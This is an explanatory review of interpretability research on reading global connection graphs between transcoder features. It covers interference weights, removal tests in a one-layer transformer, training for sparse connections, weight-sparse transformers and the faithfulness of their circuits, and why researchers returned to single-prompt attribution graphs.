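Virtual weights and TWERA both leave out the information attention heads carry between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues consider adding the fixed weights through every possible head, but the number of weights would grow quickly. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so information from a feature in the first layer could reach a feature in the last through any of 132 heads. There are another 7,920 routes through two heads in different layers, and further routes through three or more.

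These weights would show what a head carries if it attends to a particular position, but not when it attends there. The team's example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku correctly chooses B. An attribution graph traces the choice to a feature that responds to text following the letter B, which doesn't explain how the model identified B as the right answer. The researchers also found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and experiments showed that they were crucial to the choice. These features apparently influence where the heads attend. Even an accurate virtual weight from them to a feature for saying "B" could not show this influence.

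Attention from one position to another depends on pairs of features, one at each position. Each head could therefore have its own table with an entry for every pair, or 10¹⁴ entries for the largest 18L dictionary. These entries would be computed through even fewer dimensions than the residual stream has, so we should expect interference in these tables too.

The graph is also missing the connections that run through attention. A feature that gets most of its input from earlier words may have no virtual weights that are both strong and meaningful, so its list of strongest connections would consist mostly of interference, which are connections that don't matter. This could explain some of the unreadable lists even if nothing is wrong with the features, and no method of filtering the direct connections would make those lists better.

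### The verdict, and attempts on open models

Ameisen and colleagues found global connections between features "rather difficult to understand", with a few exceptions. They attribute this to interference and to the missing connections through attention. They still consider global weights useful for seeing what features do across many contexts, and used them alongside attribution graphs in the rest of their work. Their conclusion is based on working with 18L and Haiku. They don't report what percentage of connections made sense, so it is hard to tell how much harder the full graph is to understand than the restricted addition graph, or whether a later dictionary has improved it.

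The closest independent attempt is WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied to three open models. It examines single features rather than the whole graph, and keeps a connection between features only if it is more than three standard deviations above the average. This filter is weak with so many candidates. The Gemma transcoder has about 16,000 features per layer, so if the connections followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in each earlier layer would pass by chance, or around 440 inputs for a feature in layer 20. This helps explain why WeightLens needed its check on candidate tokens.

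Those models had per-layer transcoders from other research groups, so the difficulty is not specific to Anthropic's models or to CLTs. But the WeightLens results don't show how common meaningless connections are.

Keeping only the strongest connections can also leave out much of what activates a feature. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about training features with fewer connections, observes that features from standard sparse autoencoders are usually slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier features. These weak influences can add up. If 80 active features each contributed 0.1 to a later feature, they would together contribute 8, more than a single strong connection contributing 5. A list of the strongest connections would include the strong one but omit the 80 weak ones, even if every connection on the list made sense.

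The more recent *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* avoids reading the raw graph of features by using both remedies that Ameisen and colleagues proposed. It restricts the features to one subject and builds a static graph of possible pathways from summaries of the features' activity. A second graph shows which of these pathways are active in a chosen passage. The static graph does not depend on any one passage, but like TWERA, it depends on the texts used to produce the summaries.

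*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the weights alone and covers a whole model. Its map shows which attention heads and neurons can pass information to one another through the residual stream. The paper says that transcoder features could be added in the same way, since they also read from and write to the stream. It also distinguishes the map, which shows every channel the weights permit, from an attribution graph, which shows the channels that one prompt uses. This difference may be manageable for heads and neurons, which number in the thousands or millions and are active on much of the text. But with millions of rarely active features, most channels on the map would connect features that are almost never active together.

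## A one-layer model in which connections can be tested by removal

The most direct test of whether a strong connection is useful is to remove it and see whether the model's predictions get worse, but this is practical only in very small networks.

Olah and colleagues used this test on their toy network of 128 features in 16 dimensions, where real weights and interference weights overlap in size. They divided the features into eight groups of 16 and chose about one in ten of the possible connections within each group, so around 205 of the network's 16,384 possible connections are real. Removing a real weight noticeably raises the network's error, while removing an interference weight leaves the error about the same or lowers it.

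They also trained a simpler toy network twice, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This fits the idea that interference comes from how a network happens to pack its features. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, later rebuilt the 128-feature network and saw the same behaviour, although to get it consistently they froze the weights that compress the inputs.

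In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic applied the removal test to a transformer trained on text, rather than to a toy network with no language in it.

### A small model written out as 331 million weights

Their model has a single attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and the model has about 2.9 million parameters in total. The researchers trained it on roughly 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out layer normalisation so the fixed weights need no rescaling from one token to the next.

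They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer, and kept each attention head as a single unit. The transcoder makes small errors, which they add back on every token, so the rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

This rewritten model has 5,120 inputs, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions. Its 4,096 outputs are the scores of the possible next tokens. Six groups of virtual weights connect the inputs, features and outputs. The counts below are calculated from these sizes.

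| Group | What one weight sets | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | How much the current token or position raises one output score | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | How much the current token or position adds to a feature's input | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | How much an active feature raises one output score | 16.8 million |
| Input through a head to output | How much a token or position that the head attends to raises one output score | 83.9 million |
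| Input through a head to feature | How much a token or position that the head attends to adds to a feature's input | 83.9 million |
| Input to input | How strongly a head attends from one token or position to another | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The three groups that involve attention are the largest because each of the four heads has its own table. No group connects one feature to another, because a model with one MLP layer has only one set of features.

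Training did not set these 331 million weights independently. For example, the direct weights from the token "IN" to all 4,096 outputs come from one list of 256 numbers, multiplied by a matrix that every token shares. Training therefore cannot change one of these 4,096 weights without changing other weights too.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how far the weight moves the model's predictions in any direction, and helpfulness is whether it improves them.

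They calculate effectiveness with the Fisher information, a standard quantity from statistics:

fisher(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here a is the weight's contribution to each output score on a given token, and p is the model's probability for each possible next token. Var_p(a) is the variance of these contributions, with each next token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over a large body of text. If a weight raised every score equally, the probabilities would not change and the variance would be zero. The result approximates the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

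For a weight w that feeds a single output score j, the formula reduces to

fisher(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activity of the unit the weight starts from. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 onto a next token with a probability of 0.0001 then scores about 0.00045. A weight of 1 onto a next token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The smaller weight is over 200 times as effective, because it acts on a token that might plausibly come next.

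Unlike TWERA, effectiveness also gives a weight credit for silencing a feature.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability. A weight is harmful if removing it makes the loss fall.

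If the model's probabilities matched the true odds in every context, the average rise in loss from removing a weight would equal the KL divergence, and helpfulness and effectiveness would nearly coincide. Because the KL divergence is never negative, a weight can be harmful only where the model's predictions are off. The most effective weights should therefore be mostly helpful in any reasonably well-trained model.

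The measures differ greatly in how much computation they take. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for weights that do not feed an output score directly. Getting its sign right also takes a lot of text, because a weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They therefore measured helpfulness on random samples of weights from across the whole model, using a billion tokens.

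### "IN" and "utions"

The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter that appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. After "IN" it correctly predicts "E". None of the three routes to the output would produce "E" by itself. The direct route from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the MLP route to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three routes score fairly highly.

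The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training set, and it is hard to think of a word in which it would. Whenever this weight raises the probability of "utions", it lowers the probability of other tokens, including the correct one, so it can only make the loss worse.

The damage is tiny because the other routes push the score of "utions" down so far that the token stays very unlikely. This may also explain why training left the weight in place. In standard training, the pressure to lower a wrong token's score is proportional to the probability the model gives that token, so there is almost no pressure when other routes have already made the token improbable.

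Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are also pronounceable continuations in capitals. The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Weights vary much less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but its effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

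This example is stronger evidence of interference than the unused connections in 18L, which might have mattered on text outside the sample. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so nobody has to guess what they mean, and the researchers measured the harm on all of the model's training data.

### A Chinese-text feature, a French one and a newline

Large weights can be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and several tokens that stand for the first byte of a Chinese character. The vocabulary is too small to include most characters whole, so the model represents them as bytes. The feature's most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list.

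For another feature, sorting the connections by effectiveness helps only partly. The feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves these weights down the list, but weights that make the model worse remain mixed in with helpful ones among the more effective connections.

The newline feature's largest weights suggest the wrong explanation for it. The feature is strongly active only on line breaks, and its 50 highest activations all fall within repeated declarations in computer code, but the weight from the newline token is small. The largest positive weights come from positions, as if the feature depended on how far into the text a token is. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, some of which weakly activate the feature.

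Turner and colleagues found that the position weights are misleading, because position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two contributions almost cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

Attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", pushes the feature to become active. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input. As an invented example, suppose attention supplies 5 and the threshold is 4. A direct weight of 0.2 from a newline brings the total to 5.2, so the feature is active, while a direct weight of −4 from a space brings it to 1, so the feature stays off. The feature detects newlines in code because attention responds to the code and the negative weights rule out the other tokens. The researchers found these whitespace and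 newline weights, which were also the most helpful, by sorting the weights by effectiveness.

A reader who kept only the strongest positive connections would have missed this mechanism altogether.

### How much of the graph one can remove

The researchers also examined the model as a whole, using a sample of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights, and the top contained only helpful ones. Within each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight exceeded every harmful one by a factor of ten or more.

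This suggests that removing the least effective weights should increase the loss only slightly. Turner and colleagues removed them and measured the loss on text they had kept out of training.

| Share removed, least effective first | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

For comparison, the full model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats, and guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the weights therefore reduces the model's advantage over guessing by only 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first worked worse at every level. When the researchers kept only the most effective 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model's predictions became much worse.

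Effectiveness may be an imperfect filter, so the researchers checked whether a better one would leave far fewer weights by measuring helpfulness directly for 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss, about 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so raised it.

The 47.6% is weaker evidence of a dense graph than it seems, because about 44% of the sample would come out positive if the sign were random for every weight that had any effect. A firmer result is that tens of percent of the weights were helpful even when the researchers counted only those whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With a billion tokens, though, a weight can pass that test and still make almost no difference.

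Helpful weights exceed harmful ones by much more in total effect than in number. Together, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% would keep 99%.

So nearly half the weights help, yet 85% of them can be removed with little increase in loss. This is possible because a weight counts as helpful whether it improves the loss by a billionth of a nat or by 10,000 times as much. Most of the helpful weights have tiny effects, and removing many millions of them raises the loss by less than a tenth of a nat in total.

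The estimates based on total helpfulness also fit the pruning results reasonably well. As a rough check, suppose the effects of single weights add up to the model's 4.94-nat advantage over random guessing. Keeping the 13.6% of weights that account for 99% of the helpfulness would then raise the loss by about 0.05 nats, close to the 0.07 nats measured with 15% of the weights left. Keeping only the 2.43% that account for 90% would raise it by about half a nat, so a graph of those weights would describe a noticeably worse model.

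The 2.43% estimate is also uncertain because it rests on about 190 weights in the sample. If one weight in 100,000 is exceptionally helpful, the model contains about 3,300 such weights, but a sample of this size would probably include none. The real concentration could therefore be greater than estimated.

Even the most favourable figure leaves a large graph, because the rewriting multiplied the number of weights by more than 100. Keeping 2% of them leaves about 6.6 million, more than twice the original 2.9 million. Returning to the original size would mean discarding over 99%. Turner and colleagues think the increase might still be worthwhile if people could understand nearly all the remaining weights. Even for this one-layer language model, one person reading the 6.6 million weights at ten seconds each, without breaks, would need about two years.

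### Whether a different basis would help

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not enough. They suspect that no method of scoring these weights will do much better than theirs, and that the obstacle is the basis, meaning the set of units used to describe the computation. The same model can have many connections in one basis and few in another.

The paper gives the example of tokens that end words, which tend to lead to tokens that begin new ones. If there were 1,000 tokens of each kind, using a separate weight for each pair would take a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it would take 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second.

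The model's original 2.9 million parameters are a compact description of it, but nobody can read them, and the paper does not produce a basis that is both compact and readable. There are other ways to explain why so many weights remain.

One explanation is that the transcoder is not good enough. Turner and colleagues say that it contains several polysemantic features. A feature with two unrelated meanings needs the connections for both, so it will have more helpful weights than a cleaner feature. Olah and colleagues had pointed out that even when features are only slightly impure, some interference weights help training a little and so look useful. But an imperfect transcoder can't be the whole explanation, because about 63% of the weights have no transcoder feature at either end. These weights connect tokens and positions to one another or to outputs. In every group, the sampled helpfulness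 values were spread roughly evenly around zero, with slightly more on the helpful side.

The attention heads are a more serious candidate. About 82% of the weights run through a head or determine where one attends, and the researchers think all four heads probably do several jobs each. If so, each head's table mixes the connections for all its jobs. Splitting the heads into single-purpose parts would create more tables, and the graph would shrink only if those tables were mostly empty. If this explanation is right, the units are wrong, as Turner and colleagues say, but the fault is specifically in the heads, where researchers could work on it.

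A third possibility is that the graph is dense because predicting text depends on many small regularities. Many pairs of tokens in English follow one another slightly more or less often than chance, and a model gains a little from learning each one. A single layer has few opportunities to combine them into broader rules. Some of the millions of slightly helpful weights might therefore accurately record small facts about the language, and in that case no change of basis would condense them all. The concentration of helpfulness in a few percent of the weights is compatible with this, since a model could have a small set of important rules and many minor exceptions.

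Better filters may have more to offer than this suggests, because helpfulness is measured by removing one weight at a time, which can mislead when weights work together. In the newline feature, the two sets of position weights nearly cancel. Removing one weight would upset that balance and could raise the loss, while replacing both sets with a constant would probably change little. Single removals could therefore make weights look necessary even when they could all be discarded together.

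Arora and colleagues made this objection to the removal test in the toy network. They trained a mask, a set of scores that rank the weights by which to keep first, by repeatedly switching off many weights at once and adjusting the scores to keep the loss low. The mask separated useful weights from interference much better than raw size, ERA or TWERA did. The network performed better without the interference the mask had identified than it did with all its weights. The toy network had a sparse target to find, so the result does not show that the language model has one. But it does mean that someone should try a learned mask on the language model before blaming the basis for everything that remains.

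*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives some indirect support for changing the units. It factors a pretrained model's weights into units that each have few connections, without training a separate dictionary. It points out that an explanation with few components can still have a great many connections if each component reads and writes along every dimension, and it presents sparse connections as a useful requirement in their own right. However, the method is meant to extract circuits efficiently, not to produce one readable graph for all text.

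*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) looks for structure in a model's parameters instead of its activity. Turner and colleagues expect methods that split up the parameters to face similar interference, because the components would still pass information through the narrow residual stream.

### From one layer to many

The one-layer model shows that a trained transformer can have large weights that only do harm, and that size alone is a poor way to find the useful weights. Both results also hold for the direct weights from tokens to outputs, so they don't depend on the transcoder. They occur because too many units share too few dimensions, which is also true of large models.

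It provides much less evidence about the feature-to-feature connections that make up most of a large global graph, because this model has none. Every weight here has a token, a position or an output score on at least one end, which makes it easier to judge than a connection between two features that people know only from sample texts.

The density figures are even harder to carry over to deeper models. A deeper model can build features for word endings or parts of speech in its early layers and reuse them later, which might make its graph sparser for its size. It also has more features sharing limited space, which should produce more interference. Turner and colleagues' model was still improving when they stopped training it, so some of its harmful weights might have disappeared with more training. In Olah and colleagues' simpler toy network, longer training made the interference weights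 more regular but did not remove them.

Small models may also differ from large ones in how many jobs each neuron has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in large language models have one main job. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, put the share at roughly 90%. Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated in places. If the claim holds, the neurons of large models may offer a better basis than the units of a tiny model suggest. The interference between "IN" and "utions" would remain, because it arises between two tokens with no neuron in between.

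The removal test does not scale. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even with 331 million weights, and Turner and colleagues say that neither of their measures would be practical for most connections in a frontier model. Researchers studying frontier models therefore still have to rely on substitutes such as TWERA. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model was asked which of several similar-looking features would change another model's answer when suppressed. It did modestly better when it was also given each feature's strongest connections to later features, as measured by TWERA, though the test used only ten groups of features.

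## Training for fewer connections

The methods described so far take a finished dictionary and try to separate useful connections from interference. Ordinary training rewards a transcoder for having few active features, but not for having few connections. Some researchers have therefore trained for sparse connections directly, either in the dictionaries or in the language model itself.

### A switch on every virtual weight

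Jacob Drori tried this with transcoders in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025). He used Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, and gave each layer a CLT for the MLP outputs and a sparse autoencoder for the attention output, each with 4,096 features. Connections to the attention features run through the fixed matrices that determine what each head copies, so the graph includes information from other tokens.

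Each virtual weight V_st gets a switch M_st, which is either 1 or 0. Leaving out constants, a later feature's activation is

a_t = σ( Σ M_st V_st a_s ), summed over earlier features s,

where σ is the dictionary's activation function. If the switch is 0, the two features are unconnected on every text. The calculation runs layer by layer, so each feature sees only what its remaining connections deliver. There are exceptions: every feature still reads the original token embedding directly, and the attention patterns and normalisation scales come from the original model.

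The forward pass sets each switch by rounding a trainable number between 0 and 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Drori calculated the gradient as if the number had not been rounded, a standard trick called a straight-through estimator.

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice, once on the model's real activations (the ordinary run) and once using only the connections that are switched on (the sparse run). The loss adds the reconstruction errors of both runs, a term that keeps the sparse run faithful to the ordinary one, and a penalty on switched-on connections. Without the ordinary run, errors from early layers would pile up and destabilise training, and the sparse version might reach the right outputs by a mechanism the original model does not use.

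In principle, this addresses two problems of filtering by co-activation. An interference weight doesn't reduce the error, so the penalty should switch it off. A strong inhibitory weight reduces the error by keeping a later feature inactive, so it can remain even if the two features it connects are never active together.

### What the sparse graph looked like

Drori trained the dictionaries with six different penalties. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but even with every connection available it stayed above that of standard dictionaries, because each layer passes its errors to the next. Sparsity therefore accounts for only part of the extra error. Many features also stopped activating during training in both kinds of dictionary, and the sparse run had fewer live features than the standard dictionaries.

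He then examined a version in which the median live feature had about 100 connections. To avoid picking favourable cases, he took the first three live features from each of four dictionaries and looked at some of their strongest inputs.

| Later feature responds to | A strongly connected earlier feature responds to | Does it make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words after "of" | Forms of "of" | Yes |
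| News about companies or countries | "Business" and "corporation" | Yes |
| Two or three of something, as in "three apples" | "Multi-", "double-" and "twin-" | Partly |
| Tokens after a "y" | Tokens after "digital", "visual" and "real" | No |

The first feature in the table had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. One general "of" feature would have been enough, but the dictionary had split it into many narrower ones. A mask can remove connections that do nothing, but it cannot merge 100 useful connections that all carry the same information.

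Drori doubted that these connections were much more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, though he had not compared them. He expected obvious gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs, but not yet that it produces a more readable graph.

### The memory cost

With F features per dictionary, each pair of dictionaries needs F² switches, or about 17 million at 4,096 features. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Storing a two-byte number for every possible connection in 18L's largest CLT would take roughly 100 terabytes.

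Drori suggests training without the mask at first, then using co-activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature. Memory use would then grow in proportion to the number of features. But this shortcut would probably discard the strong inhibitory connections that the mask could otherwise keep.

### Measuring how few connections are enough

Drori's results are hard to compare with those of other designs because he reports connections and error only for his own dictionaries. The SCALAR benchmark provides a common measure for any two dictionaries in the same model. Fillingham and colleagues built it alongside their Staircase autoencoders.

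The researchers estimate how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one on sample texts, using integrated gradients, which add up an input's effect as its value moves from a baseline to its actual level. They rank all the connections, keep the top n, and recompute each later feature from its remaining inputs. They then measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the pruned model's. Repeating this for different values of n gives a curve, and the area under it is the absolute score. A low score means that a few connections reproduce the model's predictions well. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

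The baseline was a standard autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. The researchers compared it with their Staircase design and with Jacobian autoencoders, whose training penalises the sensitivity of later features to earlier ones. These are the combined results for the four layers of their toy model:

| Design | Part of the model between the dictionaries | Absolute score | Relative score |
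|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | MLP layer | 8.5% better | 8.5% better |
| Staircase | MLP layer and the residual stream around it | 19.2% better | 59.7% better |
| Staircase | Whole transformer block, with attention | 29.5% worse | 63.2% better |

The last row looks contradictory because Staircase dictionaries grow from layer to layer. Around the final block, the earlier dictionary is four times the standard size and the later one five times, so there are 20 times as many possible connections. The absolute score was 126% worse than the baseline, but the relative score, which divides by the number of possible connections, was 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can inflate the relative score, and that the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

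For someone reading the graph, the number of connections matters more than the share of possible connections. Measured by number, Staircase did best around the MLP, but the standard autoencoder did best across whole blocks, where Jacobian autoencoders could not be trained effectively. In GPT-2 small, the researchers report a 38.7% improvement for Staircase on the relative score, which also doesn't measure the number of connections.

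SCALAR also differs from a measure of global graph sparsity because it ranks connections by their effects on sample texts, and those effects pass through the model's nonlinear layers. A good score therefore does not mean that the two dictionaries have few large virtual weights.

### Making the language model itself sparse

A more drastic approach is to train a language model whose own weights are mostly zero. The nodes of the graph are then the model's neurons and attention channels, and the edges are its nonzero weights, so no transcoder is needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers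 also allowed only about one activation in four to be nonzero.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. At the same loss on the tasks, the circuits of a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

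The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in all, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without starting from the task.

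A circuit for closing nested lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and then applies a threshold. From this, the team predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it as if it were simple. Both mistakes occurred, and the second occurred even in the unpruned model. These confirmed predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size is.

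This circuit would be much harder to read from the whole graph, because its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network and the parts left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. Gao called the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" in an announcement post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Each circuit uses the same weights on every prompt, but the team found it by starting from a task, much as Ameisen and colleagues restricted their graph to addition.

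### Capability and scale

When Gao and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less accurately. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, partly because each neuron then had fewer connections.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The team does not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists unstable training and scaling as the method's main limitations.

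### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer models trained on simple stories. He mostly confirmed the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on a third task, about question marks. The circuits also looked readable, and he then tested whether they matched what the full model was doing.

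For one test, Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In all the examples used to find the circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori then tested prompts with two names of the same gender, where the two rules give different answers. On these, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 found a circuit that did well enough on the original examples. Many of those circuits were small and accurate on the original task but gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts, which shows that they followed a rule the model did not.

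Other tests showed how this can happen. In a pruned circuit for choosing "he" or "she", an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. One node was negative for female names in a pruned circuit and positive for male names in the full model. Drori also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". This circuit was harder to find than the one for the real pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes, but it should not exist at all if the search only uncovers what the model already does.

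Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Removing many nodes at once changes the inputs to those that remain, and a search that selects only for accuracy and small size can find circuits that rely on this change. He also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. He thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. His results therefore do not refute the quotation-mark or bracket circuits, and the successful predictions about brackets are evidence for the bracket circuit. His results do weaken the 16-fold comparison, because a small circuit is an advantage only if it describes the model correctly.

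A reply to the post proposes a stricter test, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of discarded nodes whose removal does the most damage. A circuit that works only because the effects of the discarded nodes happen to cancel out should fail this test.

### Follow-ups in 2026

A second group has had trouble with circuits from sparse training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* compares a weight-sparse model with a version of GPT-2 small in which the researchers replaced each of the 48 attention and MLP matrices with the product of two sparse ones. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights and nearly the same loss (3.45 and 3.44). On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the weight-sparse model barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. The factored GPT-2's circuits were necessary on all four.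 The researchers trained the weight-sparse model themselves, without limiting its activity, so it may not represent OpenAI's models fairly.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more favourable to sparse training and looks at single weights instead of whole circuits. For ordinary models, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses the attention patterns that Drori's transcoders had to take from the original model. After GPT-2 was trained further to make its attention sparse, its attribution graphs needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions to account for 90% of the influence through attention. This simplifies graphs for single prompts but does not yet produce a global graph.

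### Are ordinary models sparse inside?

These experiments show that researchers can build models and replacement models with few connections, but not that ordinary models compute this sparsely. The dense graph of the one-layer model suggests that they may not, at least in the units studied so far.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to look for a link between them, using "bridges" to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they could still compute it through different connections. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes toy cases in which a transcoder matches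 a layer's output by a different mechanism, so a close match doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

A dense layer can also hide a sparse computation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. When they trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. They also trained a transcoder on one of the sparse layers, matching its number of features and level of activity to the layer's neurons. The vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with those of the closest real neurons, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Virtual weights calculated from such vectors could look dense even if the true connections were sparse.

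Sparse weights do not guarantee a simple computation either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular. The factored GPT-2 is more relevant here because it starts from an ordinary model and has about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices. But those weights connect its units to individual dimensions of the model's internal vectors, not to other readable features, and the researchers caution against assuming that each unit has a single meaning.

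## Why researchers went back to one prompt at a time

Researchers have mostly got around the problems of the global graph by studying one prompt at a time. Olah and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that avoiding interference weights "was our primary motivation for studying attribution graphs", the single-prompt method that Anthropic had presented in *Circuit Tracing* four months earlier. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues had already traced single prompts, as well as reading fixed weights.

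Anthropic researchers also had more success with single prompts when they tested a possible successor to the transcoder. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced an MLP layer with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active on any token. They first looked for the pairs of features that interact most strongly through each transformation, whatever the text. The results were hard to interpret, presumably because of interference again. Attribution graphs of single prompts worked better, although some of the transformations in them seemed redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transformation.

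### What fixing the prompt changes

Fixing the prompt removes every feature that is inactive on it. With an average of 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt in 18L has about 1,760 active features, which form roughly 1.5 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in the full dictionary. A large weight between a feature for game names and one for contract law disappears unless both are active. If both are, the weight contributes to the later feature's input on that prompt, even if it is interference.

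On a single prompt, attention patterns also become known numbers. If the fixed weight between two features through an attention head is 3, and the head gives the earlier position 20% of its attention, the strength of that path is 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their actual values and add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The resulting model, which they call a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. They compare this to approximating a curve by a straight line at one point, which is exact there and may be wrong further away.

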